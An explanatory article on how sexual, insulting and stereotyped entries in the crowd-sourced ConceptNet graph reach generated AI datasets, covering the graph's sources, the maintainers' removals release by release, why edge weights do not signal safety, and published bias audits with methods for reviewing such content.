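# Offensive and sexual content in datasets generated from crowd-sourced common-sense graphs, and how to review for it

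## Common-sense graphs and the datasets generated from them

A common-sense graph is a database of everyday facts stored as links between words or short phrases, such as "a car is a vehicle", "a knife can cut" and "butter is in the refrigerator". Artificial intelligence researchers generate questions and sentences from these graphs to train language systems or test their knowledge of everyday life. ConceptNet, one of the most widely used graphs, takes much of its content from internet volunteers, many of them anonymous. Some of its entries are sexual, insulting or hateful, and a program that generates examples from the graph will use those entries too.

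Lin, Wang and Byrne (2023), in *FVQA 2.0*, encountered sexual and offensive content while generating questions about photographs, partly from ConceptNet. They report in their ethics statement that human annotators removed such items, but accept that a few may remain and that systems trained on the data may repeat them to users. They ask developers who copy the method to include a similar review.

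### ConceptNet and its sources

ConceptNet stores each fact as a triple of a first term, a relation and a second term. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2017) represents the fact that a dog has a tail as (dog, HasA, tail). The terms are ordinary words and phrases in many languages. The relations come from a fixed list, which has 36 core relations in version 5.5. The *Relations* page of ConceptNet's documentation illustrates UsedFor with (bridge, UsedFor, cross water), IsA with (car, IsA, vehicle) and AtLocation with (butter, AtLocation, refrigerator). Many triples share a term, so together they form a graph in which the terms are points and the relations are labelled lines between them.

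A term in ConceptNet usually represents a word rather than a single meaning. The entry for "lead" covers every sense of the word, so a word with one innocent sense and one vulgar sense can have links from both. Each triple also has a weight, which is a rough guide to how far to trust it. ConceptNet's July 2017 FAQ calls these weights "made-up numbers" in the code that imports each source. A high weight mostly reflects where the triple came from and doesn't measure whether it is fit to show anyone.

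The same FAQ puts the size of the graph at about 28 million triples, but counts differ by release and method. Speer and colleagues gave over 21 million for release 5.5, while PyKEEN, a graph-data software library, lists 34,074,917 for release 5.7. The English part of release 5.7 has 3.4 million triples, according to *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (2020). That is still far too many to read, since one person spending an assumed ten seconds on each would need about 9,400 hours.

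The triples come from several kinds of source:

- Open Mind Common Sense, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab in 1999, asked volunteers to type everyday facts into a website.
- Verbosity, an online word game, collected facts from anonymous players as a by-product of play.
- Wiktionary, the dictionary that volunteers write and edit, supplied 18.1 million of the triples in release 5.5, or roughly 85 per cent.
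- WordNet, a database of English words from Princeton University, is the main example of the resources that experts built.

Wiktionary supplies a large share of ConceptNet, but Speer and colleagues say that much of the graph's character comes from Open Mind Common Sense and the games. These sources express many different relations, such as UsedFor and PartOf. Dataset builders tend to want these relations because a question about what a bridge is for is more interesting than one about its synonyms. A builder who keeps them therefore probably ends up with a larger share of material from volunteers and players than the whole graph contains. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Conceptnet5* repeats the maintainers' warning that the raw volunteer sentences are "not necessarily true, useful, or appropriate".

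### Four ways to turn triples into data

Cost is one reason to generate data from a graph. For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write questions around ConceptNet triples, and each finished question cost $0.33. For *mCSQA*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) used a language model for most of the same work, which cut the cost to $0.002 per question. At those rates, the 12,247 questions in CommonsenseQA would cost about $4,000 with the first method and about $25 with the second.

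Generating questions from a graph by program also improves coverage. People who choose their own facts return to the same few, and Lin and colleagues found that an earlier hand-written dataset had used only 4,216 of roughly 220,000 available triples. A program can work through the rest. The triple also supplies the answer, so nobody has to label it. For example, the correct answer to a question built from (bottle, UsedFor, store liquid) is "bottle".

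The simplest method is to fill templates. A template is a sentence with a gap, such as "what is used for ___ in this image?", which Lin and colleagues extracted from an existing question. The triple (bottle, UsedFor, hold water) fills the gap with "holding water" and provides the answer. Filling a template does not test whether the result is sensible or decent, and even a harmless triple can produce a false sentence. *Small Models, Big Impact* (2025) has a table that maps each ConceptNet relation to an English phrase, and its phrase for AtLocation is "is a typical location for". The wording matches ConceptNet's documentation, but the documentation's own examples put the location second, so a program that keeps the terms in their stored order will produce "butter is a typical location for a refrigerator".

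Crowd workers can write the questions instead. Talmor and colleagues showed each worker a term with three others that share the same relation to it, for example "river" with "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The worker then wrote three questions, each with a different one of the three as its only right answer. For "bridge", one worker asked where to stand on a river to watch water fall without getting wet. Workers may balk at turning an offensive or sexual triple into a question. But the later quality check only tested whether other workers could find the right answer, so a crude question with a clear answer would pass.

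A third approach is to train a model on the triples to produce new ones. In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) took a language model already trained on ordinary text and trained it further to complete triples. Given "take a nap" and the relation Causes, it should produce something like "have energy". Human judges accepted 91.7 per cent of its ConceptNet-style completions as correct. Reviewing the graph helps less here than with templates, because a trained model can produce offensive triples that were never in the graph. Some of its output may also come from the text it was first trained on.

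The last method is to prompt a language model with material from the graph. Sakai and colleagues built a dataset in eight languages by giving GPT-3.5 small groups of ConceptNet terms and asking it to write the questions. One English question is about the purpose of hand gestures while driving, and the answer is "giving signal to". The savings over crowd-written questions came partly from having people read fewer questions. The same model tried to answer every question, and crowd workers checked only the ones it got wrong. In the English test set, the model had answered 1,071 of 1,363 questions correctly, so about 79 per cent went in without that human check. An automatic filter did screen the questions for violence, sexual content and hate speech.

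### What counts as inappropriate

An inappropriate item is a triple or generated example that is sexual, insulting, hateful or otherwise unfit for the people who will use the dataset. The same item can be fine in one dataset and unfit in another because their users differ. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) makes a similar distinction for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures whose categories come from WordNet. Some of those categories are offensive in themselves, while others are inoffensive but do not belong in a dataset for recognising pictures.

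Four kinds of unwanted content often get lumped together, and they need different handling.

Whether sexual content is acceptable depends more on the audience than it does for other kinds of objectionable content. Sexual content can be true, politely worded and, in a medical dataset, necessary. Talmor and colleagues print a sample question about how a person begins to attract another person for reproducing. The right answer is "kiss", and "have sex" is one of the wrong answers. Few researchers would object to that question in a benchmark, but many parents would object to it in a quiz for six-year-olds.

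Slurs and insults are offensive words in themselves, so they remain a problem even when the fact is accurate, as when a dictionary correctly defines a slur. They also appear in resources written by experts. *Towards Fairer Datasets* describes reports of racial and sexual slurs in WordNet. When the ImageNet team chose its categories in 2009, it excluded every one whose definition had a label such as "derogatory" or "slur", but offensive categories remained.

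Stereotypes about groups are harder to catch because each word in the triple may be polite on its own, so a list of forbidden words would be little use. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021) examined more than 100,000 ConceptNet triples containing words for groups of people and used classifiers to estimate how favourable they were. Stereotypes are also the kind of harm on which reasonable people disagree most. Sakai and colleagues say that despite their screening they cannot guarantee a dataset free of social bias, and that it is hard to decide which pieces of common sense amount to bias.

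Plain falsehoods are by far the most common of the four. *From Knowledge Augmentation to Multi-tasking* (2022) cites an evaluation in which people judged 15.5 per cent of ConceptNet's assertions false or vague, and according to the project's own FAQ, isolated mistakes can be expected to persist. A false triple about refrigerators is a defect in the data, but it insults nobody and does not by itself make an item inappropriate in the sense above. If reviewers count falsehoods and slurs together, the falsehoods will probably far outnumber the slurs, and the total will be almost useless for judging how offensive the dataset was.

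One triple can belong to several kinds at once. The example in that title, (lawyer, HasProperty, dishonest), is an insult, a stereotype about a profession, and false as a general statement. A reviewer who can select only one category can't record all of this.

### How far researchers still use these graphs

Work from 2025 and 2026 still draws on ConceptNet, even though language models can now write plausible common-sense questions without a graph. The examples below range from direct copying to slight influence, but they cannot show how common the practice is.

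*Questions beyond Pixels* (2026) uses ConceptNet directly to help generate questions about satellite and aerial images. The method takes the nouns from an image's caption, looks up triples that contain them and uses templates to turn the triples into sentences, such as "boat is atlocation of water". It selects triples by their similarity to the caption, which doesn't screen out offensive or sexual content. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) queries ConceptNet for parts of familiar objects to build a test of whether language models understand how parts relate to wholes. *Small Models, Big Impact* uses a phrase table to turn ConceptNet triples into text for adapting small models to languages with little written material.

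ConceptNet also reaches new work through other resources. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) takes 5,000 CommonsenseQA questions and has a language model write new answer options for them. Two annotators checked whether the options made sense for 250 of the questions. Unsuitable wording in the original questions could therefore survive in a benchmark whose builders never looked at ConceptNet. The graph in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* extends ATOMIC, a graph about the causes and effects of everyday events, and added 172,000 ConceptNet triples after heavy selection and some crowdsourced validity checks. *PCoKG* (2026), which calls ConceptNet widely used, lists several newer graphs modelled on ATOMIC, including one about emotion and a Chinese one about conversation. Templates are also still used with this family of graphs, as in *The Maskability Index* (2026), which uses them to put ATOMIC-style relations,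 along with AtLocation and CapableOf, into sentences for a language model.

The graph has little influence on some other datasets. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) uses ConceptNet only to observe that words occurring together in an older dataset tend to lie within two links of each other in the graph. The method picks two such words, such as "bicycle" and "ride", and a language model adds a third, such as "path". The new data need not include any of the graph's triples, so bad entries are unlikely to carry over, and reviewers should focus on the language model instead.

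Some of this work relies on old copies of the graph. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), which uses ConceptNet for inference between sentences and not to build a dataset, assumes the English triples of release 5.7, from April 2019. A year later, in *ConceptNet 5.8* (2020), Speer announced stronger filtering of offensive word links, which was not applied to the older file.

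## How bad entries get into the graph, and what its maintainers remove

The stronger filtering in ConceptNet 5.8 followed several earlier clean-ups. Volunteers had typed in some of the bad entries, players of a word game had supplied others as clues, and a program had copied others from a dictionary, so the maintainers needed a different remedy for each source.

### Volunteers on Open Mind Common Sense

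*The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) explains that the Open Mind Common Sense website let people write in plain English because the project wanted the largest possible audience and couldn't expect ordinary people to learn a formal logical language. About 25 activities prompted volunteers for different kinds of facts. In one, volunteers read a two-sentence story about a man with a cold who goes to the doctor, then typed whatever background knowledge came to mind. Others gave them sentences to complete, such as "A hammer is for ___" or "People want ___".

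The gaps made the sentences easier for a program to parse, but a volunteer could still type an obscenity after "People want". Singh also kept the free-text activities, out of concern that gaps alone would capture only a small part of what people know. The site encouraged volunteers to write sentences that "even a child could understand", but that advice was about simplicity and wouldn't have stopped anyone from entering offensive content.

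By 2002 about 8,000 people had entered about 400,000 items. Singh's team sorted them with around 90 text patterns, and roughly a third of the items matched none. The patterns tested only the form of a sentence, so a hateful sentence with the right form would match just as a harmless one would. Statements about the properties of people made up 4.8 per cent of the collection, or about 19,000 items, and are an obvious place to look for insults and stereotypes. Singh does not describe anyone reading the entries for offensive content.

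A few years later, Zuckerman, a blogger who talked with Singh in 2005, reported informally on the quality of the data. He wrote that Singh had been pleasantly surprised by how little bogus data came in. By then roughly 16,000 registered users had contributed more than 750,000 items. Zuckerman wondered whether vandals stayed away because, unlike on Wikipedia, hardly anyone would see what they wrote. That's plausible, but it would also mean that few people could report bad entries. Neither of them gave a figure for the amount of bogus data, and "bogus" could mean either nonsense or obscenity.

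The maintainers later found vandalism in this data. They also wrote filters against what Speer called "a few particularly unhelpful contributors and topic areas". If a few accounts caused much of the trouble, removing everything from those accounts takes far less work than reading hundreds of thousands of sentences. But it leaves in the entries of ordinary contributors who typed one crude joke or sincerely believed a stereotype.

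ConceptNet no longer takes facts directly from the public. Its FAQ instead points contributors to Wiktionary, whose content eventually enters the graph. New vandalism can no longer arrive through the old website, but entries from the 2000s remain unless someone has removed them.

### Clues from Verbosity

In the game Verbosity, one player describes a word by completing set phrases, and a partner tries to guess it. The completed phrases then become facts about the word. The archived blog of ConceptNet (2010) announced in September 2009 that the project's database included data from the game.

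Players have a reason to write clues that lead their partner to the answer. A clue can do that even if it is a sexual association, an insult, or a hint that makes no sense as a fact about the world.

The maintainers filtered bad answers from the game with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that a program applies without anyone reading each item. Speer doesn't explain the rules or say how much they removed. Rules like these tend to work best on answers that are malformed in a recognisable way. An offensive clue that is grammatical would be harder to catch, so a builder should not assume that the Verbosity data in ConceptNet is clean.

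### Dictionary definitions without their labels

The Wiktionary entries that caused problems were appropriate in the dictionary itself, unlike vandalism and bad clues, which are failures of the source. People look up offensive words to find out what they mean. A good dictionary defines such a word, labels it as offensive, gives its origin and perhaps includes a note on why not to use it.

ConceptNet has no place for most of that. For example, Wiktionary may define a slur for people of some nationality using the ordinary name of the nationality, and label the slur "offensive". When ConceptNet's program imported such a definition, it kept the two terms and a link between them, but not the label. The link could be read from either end, so someone who looked up the ordinary word could get back what Speer described as "a list of hateful synonyms".

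A dataset generated from a list of harmless words, such as nationalities or occupations, can still contain slurs if the graph links those words to them. A program that looks up related terms in the graph, perhaps to vary the wording of a question or to find plausible wrong answers, can pick up the slurs. Word vectors trained on the graph, which represent each word as a list of numbers, can learn those associations too.

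The release notes for ConceptNet 5.8 describe two remedies. The program that reads Wiktionary now records labels such as "offensive" and "slur" so that the build process can leave out the definitions that carry them. The exclusion applies to individual definitions, so a word that is vulgar in one sense can keep its ordinary senses. The maintainers use the same mechanism to drop archaic and obsolete definitions.

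The other remedy is a longer blocklist, a file in which the maintainers list by hand the links to exclude. They need it because Wiktionary's volunteers label offensive words inconsistently. The ImageNet team had similar trouble with WordNet's labels.

Speer checked many of the words to see whether the filtering had worked, but acknowledged that she had not checked them all and could only really do this in English. She asked users to email her about any links that should be removed.

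The language limit matters more because version 5.8 also added new material. The maintainers updated the French and German editions of Wiktionary from their 2016 versions to their 2020 versions, which added four years of new words and details. Each edition also defines words from hundreds of other languages. The release therefore had better filtering in English but also contained newer dictionary material that Speer could not easily check. The maintainers did not update the English edition because its formatting had changed and the import program could no longer read it, so the filter could not use any "offensive" labels that English editors had added since the last import.

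Speer also reported that the filtering did not significantly change ConceptNet's scores on semantic benchmarks, which test how well a system captures the meanings of words. This is evidence that removing offensive links doesn't make the graph less capable. But a benchmark score can stay the same whether a filter removes nearly all of the slurs or only half of them, and these benchmarks don't measure the quality of questions generated from the graph.

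### What the maintainers removed, release by release

The following removals, made for reasons of quality or harm, come from ConceptNet's *Changelog* (2019) for releases up to 5.7 and from the project's blog for 5.8.

| Release | Date | What the maintainers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | September 2013 | The whole of ReVerb, a collection of statements extracted from web pages by program, which they could not filter well enough |
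| 5.5.0 | November 2016 | The whole of GlobalMind, a source for several languages, because they were not confident of its quality |
| 5.5.1 | November 2016 | Some vandalism in the Open Mind Common Sense data |
| 5.5.5 | July 2017 | Some harmful triples from disruptive or confused Open Mind Common Sense contributors |
| 5.8 | May 2020 | Wiktionary definitions labelled offensive or a slur, and further links on the blocklist |

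None of these entries includes a count. Speer classed ConceptNet 5.5.5 as a "minor" change, meaning that its fixes didn't affect a large number of links, but in a graph of about 28 million triples that could still be thousands. A builder can learn from the record which problems the maintainers noticed, but would have to audit the graph itself to measure how common they were or what share remains.

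The maintainers had already filtered out some of the harmful triples that they removed in the 5.5.5 release. Those triples had come back because a change in how ConceptNet stored its terms stopped the older filters from working.

Speer doesn't identify the change, but the *Changelog* lists a likely candidate. Before release 5.5.0, ConceptNet reduced English words to a root form, so "words" became "word". From 5.5.0 on, it kept "words" as a separate term. A filter that looked for the old root form would no longer match a plural and would let the triple through without an error message. An earlier release had made a similar silent change to hyphens, turning "mother-in-law" into "mother_in_law". If the 5.5.0 change was the cause, the bad triples were back in the graph for about eight months.

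The same release included word vectors that the maintainers had adjusted to reduce stereotypes. The adjustment did not change the triples, so it does not help someone who generates questions directly from the graph.

### Why edge weights are not a safety signal

Discarding every triple, or edge, below some weight probably won't rid a dataset of offensive material, since the FAQ describes the weights as made-up numbers.

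In *Can anyone tell me the meaning of the weight value in ConceptNet?*, Liu (2015) asked the project's mailing list how to interpret the weights. Speer confirmed that a triple gets a higher weight if several people entered it or several sources contain it, and later explained that the total is the sum of the weights from all the supporting sources. Programmers had set the weight for each source ad hoc, in the code that imports it.

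In 2018 another user on the list, Dimitris Diochnos, worked out the usual values from the code and data of release 5.6:

| Source | Weight |
|---|---|
| ConceptNet 4, which holds the older volunteer data | 1.0 |
| Wiktionary | 0.25 or 1.0 |
| WordNet | 1.0 or 2.0 |
| Verbosity | 4,875 different values, from 0.1 to 15.414 |

A triple's weight is a rough measure of agreement, and people can agree on a stereotype, so filtering by weight can keep offensive triples and remove harmless ones. If five volunteers enter the same insult about lawyers and one enters a harmless fact about teapots, at 1.0 per contribution, the insult has a weight of 5 and the fact has a weight of 1. A builder who keeps only triples above 1.5 will lose the fact and keep the insult, along with any slur that WordNet supplied at 2.0 and any crude Verbosity clue with a high value. A high threshold may even make the problem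 worse, since many people would enter the same widely shared prejudices.

ConceptNet 4 gave each statement a score, and researchers commonly discarded statements that scored zero or less. In release 5.6, every English statement from ConceptNet 4 had a weight of at least 1.0. Diochnos also asked whether the maintainers had left out the low-scoring statements when they imported the data or had imported them with the same default weight as the rest, but nobody in the thread answered. If they were imported with the default weight, users could no longer filter them out by score.

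### Whether any release has followed 5.8

Release 5.8 appears to be ConceptNet's last. *Posts about ConceptNet* (Speer, 2021) lists no later one. In the final post, dated 16 April 2021, Speer announced her departure from Luminoso, the company where she had worked on ConceptNet, and said she could no longer update that copy of the site. She wrote that ConceptNet would continue and gave a new address for future updates. The code repository was updated in January 2023, but a code update is not a new data release.

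A builder therefore can't count on the maintainers to fix the problems a review finds. In 2020, Speer offered to deal with reported links by email, but that depended on her being able to update the site.

Even version 5.8 may take some effort to obtain. Basaldúa (2021), in *An updated prebuilt graph of version 5.8*, told the mailing list that the project's download page offered 5.7 as the latest ready-made file, although the website was running 5.8. No reply appears in the thread. Speer (2020), in *ConceptNet in Context*, had recommended the download page to anyone who only wanted to go through all the links, because they would not have to install the full system. The easiest way to get the graph therefore gave people a version without the stronger filtering, which is one reason old copies remain in use.

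### What a dataset builder should do

The first decision is which version to use. Release 5.8 is the better choice for English because it has the label-based exclusion and the longer blocklist. A builder who can't find a ready-made copy can query the project's website, if it still serves that release, or build the graph from the raw data. Building release 5.5.5 took about 30 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for a laptop but ordinary for a research server. Someone who must use 5.7, perhaps to compare results with earlier work, could apply the blocklist from the project's public code to the older file, but this would recover only part of the improvement because the blocklist was meant to cover what the labels missed.

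Speer advised researchers who need stable results to build one version and stay with it. This is sensible, but that version keeps its bad entries, so researchers need their own removal list.

Any such list has to match the way ConceptNet writes its terms. Speer's 2020 slides give the example of "SETTINGS", which ConceptNet stores as "settings", lower-case but still plural. A list that contains only "setting" will miss it. It is worth testing the list on a few terms known to be in the graph, and repeating the test after any version change, because the maintainers themselves lost filters in this way.

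The builder should also keep each triple's source. ConceptNet records which sources support each triple, and version 5.7 made it possible to query for, say, every statement from Open Mind Common Sense about a given word. Popular shortcuts omit the sources. A cleaning script by yuchenlin (2020) writes out the two terms, the relation and the weight, which doesn't measure offensiveness, but not the source. *Clean ConceptNet Data for All Languages*, a dataset that covers 304 languages, leaves out both the sources and the types of relation. Without the sources, a reviewer who finds a slur can't tell whether it came from a dictionary, a game or a vandal, and so can't look for others of the same origin.

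Which sources to exclude depends on what the dataset is for. For questions about what objects are used for or where people find them, Wiktionary's synonyms and related terms add little, and excluding them prevents slurs from being linked to ordinary words. Open Mind Common Sense is harder to give up because it supplies many of the everyday facts that make ConceptNet attractive, so it makes more sense to inspect its triples than to exclude them, starting with those about people. The game Verbosity falls in between. A cautious builder could drop triples that come only from Verbosity and keep those that another source supports, but still have someone read them, because a second source makes a triple more likely to be true but no less likely to be offensive.

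Reviewers should treat non-English material in any release with the same suspicion as an unreviewed source. If a source cannot be filtered well enough, it is reasonable to drop it entirely, as the maintainers did with ReVerb. A reviewer who finds vandalism should then check everything else from the same account, if the record identifies the contributor.

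## Auditing the graph before using it

Once a dataset builder has chosen a release of the graph, the next step is to measure how much unwanted content it contains. This is worth doing before generating any questions, because one bad triple can fill several templates, and removing it is easier than finding every question made from it.

*Lawyers are Dishonest?*, by Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Southern California, appears to be the most detailed audit of ConceptNet so far. It measures how favourably the graph describes groups of people. Its method is a good model for finding insults and stereotypes, but it does not measure sexual content, which needs a separate audit.

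### From triples to labelled sentences

The researchers started with a list of 329 target words. They took 321 of them from StereoSet, a test for stereotypes in language models, and added some that were missing, such as "Armenian". The words cover origins ("Peruvian", "Greece"), genders ("grandmother", "he"), religions ("Hindu", "church") and professions ("plumber", "judge").

They then collected more than 100,000 triples in ConceptNet 5.7, all those that had a target word as either term. If these were all English, they made up about 3 per cent of the English part of the graph.

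The classifiers needed sentences, so the team converted each triple into one using the table of phrases that COMET used. The triple behind the study's title, (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) in ConceptNet, became "lawyer is related to dishonest". The team then masked the group word, leaving something like "___ is related to dishonest", because classifiers can also be biased. A classifier that scores the word "Muslim" as negative would otherwise mark harmless statements about Muslims as negative.

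With the group masked, however, a classifier will probably label as neutral statements that are harmless about people in general but offensive about a particular group.

Two classifiers labelled every masked sentence as positive, negative or neutral. VADER, a rule-based program, scored each sentence's sentiment, or emotional tone, and the team counted scores of 0.05 or more as positive and −0.05 or less as negative. The other classifier, a language model that earlier researchers had trained for the purpose, classified regard, meaning whether a sentence portrays a group positively, negatively or neutrally. Sentiment and regard can differ in the same sentence. For example, "The lawyer was delighted to cheat the client" contains a cheerful word but portrays the lawyer negatively.

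### Scoring the targets

Mehrabi and colleagues call a positive or negative statement about a group an overgeneralisation, because it attributes a good or bad quality to every member. Each target gets a negative and a positive score:

negative score = 100 × (statements about the target labelled negative) ÷ (all statements about the target)

positive score = 100 × (statements about the target labelled positive) ÷ (all statements about the target)

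The team calculated these separately for sentiment and regard. They also measured disparity, or how much the targets differ from one another, as the variance of the scores, which is the average squared difference between each target's score and the mean. They applied the same formula to the number of statements about each target, since a graph can also cover groups unequally, with thousands of statements about one and almost none about another.

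Here is an example with three professions and invented counts:

| Target | Statements | Negative | Positive | Negative score | Positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 50 | 1 | 4 | 2% | 8% |
| Pilot | 100 | 4 | 4 | 4% | 4% |
| Lawyer | 200 | 24 | 6 | 12% | 3% |

The average negative score is 6, so the scores differ from it by −4, −2 and 6. The squares of these differences are 16, 4 and 36, which average to a variance of about 18.7. Variance is hard to picture because it is in squared units. Its square root, about 4.3 percentage points, gives the typical distance from the average.

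The disparity measure is useful only alongside the scores themselves. If all three professions had a negative score of 12 per cent, the variance would be zero, although the graph would be more insulting overall. Small counts can also produce extreme scores. A target with only one statement can only score 0 or 100 per cent, so anyone repeating the audit should set a minimum number of statements before ranking the groups.

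### Results for ConceptNet and GenericsKB

The researchers ran the same audit on GenericsKB, a collection of general statements that its makers took from the web. The statements were already sentences, so they needed no conversion. "Polarised" below means labelled either positive or negative.

| Measure | ConceptNet 5.7 | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about the targets | More than 100,000 | About 30,000 |
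| Polarised by sentiment | 4.5% (about 4,600) | 36.5% (about 11,000) |
| Polarised by regard | 3.4% (about 3,600) | 38.6% (about 11,000) |
| Variance of negative regard scores | 8.74 | 238 |
| Variance of positive sentiment scores | 20.4 | 172 |

The square root of the variance gives the typical distance from the average negative regard score, which is about 3 percentage points in ConceptNet and about 15 in GenericsKB. Part of this gap may come from the form of the data. GenericsKB's full sentences from web pages have more words that can affect a classifier's score than ConceptNet's short triples, many of which do little more than link related words.

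The ConceptNet percentages are low on average, but they vary widely between targets. The highest negative regard score for any one target was about 17 per cent, and the highest positive sentiment score was about 30 per cent. "Politician" leaned towards negative regard and "CEO" towards positive, while "psychologist" had high scores in both directions. "Muslim" stood out for negative sentiment. A builder whose templates ask about people should therefore check the scores for the groups in the questions.

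The sentiment classifier flagged 4,600 triples, which one person could read in about 13 hours at ten seconds each. Someone would need to read them before drawing conclusions, because in a sample that crowd workers labelled, only about a third of the ConceptNet statements that the regard classifier marked negative were prejudiced.

The target "british" shows how negative labels can mislead. According to the study, it had high negative and positive scores. But the phrases in its negatively labelled triples include "actual bodily harm" (a criminal offence), "accident and emergency" (a hospital department) and "blind man's buff" (a children's game). They are probably in the graph because a dictionary marked them as British usage, not because anyone was insulting the British. The phrases for "female" are more mixed and include both "cervical cancer", a medical term that sounds frightening, and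 real insults.

Ambiguous target words could distort the scores in the other direction, making the graph look slightly better than it is. The list includes "Turkey", "China" and, among the professions, "drawer". In ConceptNet's lower-case terms, these look the same as the words for the bird, the crockery and the furniture, so the audit probably also counted facts about those, most of which would be neutral.

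### How to read the headline figure

*That's Just Common Sense* (Gruet, 2022) reported the study on the university's own news site, under a headline about bias in "up to 38.6%" of the facts used by AI and a subheading that put it at more than a third. The 38.6% figure is for GenericsKB, which Gruet describes as a smaller player. Most of the introduction is about ConceptNet, where the figures were 3.4% and 4.5%. The article gives the full range further down and notes that the biases were both positive and negative, but a reader who stopped at the subheading would get a figure for ConceptNet that is about ten times too high.

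Even the correct figure is easy to misread, because it counts praise as well as prejudice. "British people are brilliant" adds to it just as an insult does. The researchers included praise because they regard favouritism as a harm too, but a builder worried about offending users will care much more about the negative labels.

The percentages also apply only to triples that contain one of the 329 words. The share of statements that insult a group is presumably much lower in the rest of ConceptNet, where most triples are about things like bridges and butter. The percentages don't apply to release 5.8 either, so anyone building a dataset from that release would have to run the audit again.

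### What this audit does not measure

For anyone building a dataset like FVQA 2.0, the audit's most important omission is sexual content. The audit skips sexual triples about household objects because they contain no target word, and its classifiers test triples about people only for whether they are favourable. Mehrabi and colleagues print the ConceptNet triple (priest, CapableOf, guess that sex is fun), which a sentiment classifier would probably score as favouritism towards priests because of the word "fun".

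The audit also misses groups that aren't on the list. The researchers acknowledge that they left out non-binary people. The four categories do not cover disability or sexual orientation, and the published religion words include several for Christians and Muslims but none for Jews or Buddhists. A builder can fix this fairly easily by adding words for the missing groups, since the rest of the procedure stays the same.

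Other problems appear only when the program combines a triple with something else. "Which object in this image would you find in a zoo?" is an ordinary question about a photograph of an elephant, but insulting if the program pairs it with a photograph of a person. The triple behind it is true and inoffensive, so no audit of the graph could flag it. Reviewers have to catch these cases after generation, by looking at each question together with its image.

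It makes sense to calculate the scores only for the relations the dataset will use. A vague RelatedTo link between "lawyer" and "dishonest" won't reach a dataset built only from relations such as UsedFor and AtLocation. But some of the study's worst examples use those two relations, including a vulgar UsedFor triple about "lady" and an AtLocation triple that places child molesters in churches.

### Audits of other open knowledge graphs

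Other researchers have audited graphs of named people, places and cultural objects. Their results have little direct bearing on ConceptNet, but some of their methods would work well on it.

Nesterov, Hollink and van Ossenbruggen (2023), in *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used*, searched for specific words instead of classifying sentences. They began with 75 English and 82 Dutch terms that museum professionals had identified as contentious, then added plurals and other forms to reach 154 and 242. They searched Wikidata, which volunteers maintain, as well as a Getty vocabulary for art and architecture, WordNet and a Dutch counterpart of WordNet.

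The search produced more than 203,000 English and 47,000 Dutch matches. Not all of these were slurs, because the list includes "descent" and "ethnic group", which the professionals advise using with care, and words such as "primitive" that also occur in phrases like "primitive data type". Of the 9,665 matches for "colored" in Wikidata's main English labels, 8,552 came from archival records about American Civil War soldiers, many of whom served in regiments with that word in their names.

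To separate the senses, the team compared the words around each match with words associated with the contentious meaning. They kept up to ten of the closest matches for each term in each dataset and language, which left 2,307 entries. Two of the authors checked a sample of 240 and judged 72 per cent relevant, so a program that deleted even just these closest matches would remove a good deal of harmless material.

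Nesterov and colleagues also checked whether the graphs warned users about these words. Mostly they did not:

| Dataset | Entries with a contentious term as a name | Entries with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 657 | 21 |
| Getty vocabulary | 91 | 14 |
| WordNet | 117 | 11 |
| Open Dutch WordNet | 79 | 10 |

WordNet marks one racial term as archaic and pejorative in one entry but lists it as an ordinary synonym in another. A builder can use warning labels to find some bad entries, but should not assume that unlabelled entries are safe.

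The audits from 2026 concentrate on who is missing from a graph. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, analysed about 6.5 million people and found that women made up 28.71 per cent of those with a stated gender. Only 1.2 per cent of entries stated an ethnicity. *FactNet* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a very large multilingual graph, with 77 per cent men and 22 per cent women. These counts are similar to Mehrabi and colleagues' comparison of how many statements each group has. They matter for fairness, but a graph with equal numbers of men and women could still contain many obscenities.

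*Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (2025) examines what programs learn from a graph's triples and reports a divide between the Global North and the Global South. Its results are therefore a less direct guide to the wording that a reviewer needs to check.

The more useful part of *FactNet* for a dataset builder is its human review. Its team decided that automatic rules could not reliably tell whether an entry was correct, so people read a sample from different parts of the graph, and the team weighted the results to represent the whole. Readers used machine translation for 41 per cent of the cases that went to adjudication, with almost no effect on measured accuracy. That is encouraging for ConceptNet's many languages, but translation is riskier for finding offensive language than for checking facts, because a translation program may turn a slur into a polite word.

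### A second audit for sexual and offensive words

A builder can audit the graph for content that the sentiment and regard scores miss. The audit needs word lists, ConceptNet's source labels and a random sample that people read.

The word lists come first because they take little effort to run. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes how to build one from Wiktionary by collecting terms that the dictionary's categories and tags mark as derogatory or insulting. The paper does this for English, French and Greek, and records every meaning of each term, including the harmless ones. It deliberately leaves out general vulgar insults that aren't aimed at a particular group, so a dataset builder would need a separate list of sexual and vulgar words, which the same method could probably supply.

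ConceptNet 5.8 already filters its dictionary data by Wiktionary's labels, so a word list built from those labels will tend to miss the same words the filter missed. It should find more in the volunteer and game data, which the filter doesn't cover. For the dictionary data, a list from another source is more useful. One candidate is the vocabulary in *Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (2025), which researchers and museum staff developed with marginalised communities.

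A triple that matches a listed word should go to a human reader rather than be deleted automatically. *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon of hateful words through history, lists both harmless and derogatory senses. "Nutter", for example, can mean someone who gathers or sells nuts. *HALTT* warns that its word counts do not distinguish between senses.

Short entries are harder to review. When a European project ran a word-based tool over 6.7 million museum and archive records, subject headings were often too short to show which sense of a word was meant, and the tool missed some terms because of gaps in the vocabulary (Taes, Truyen and colleagues, 2024, *D5.2 Recommendations to represent diversity in metadata*). A ConceptNet term is usually about as short as a subject heading, so readers should see the whole triple and, where one exists, the original sentence.

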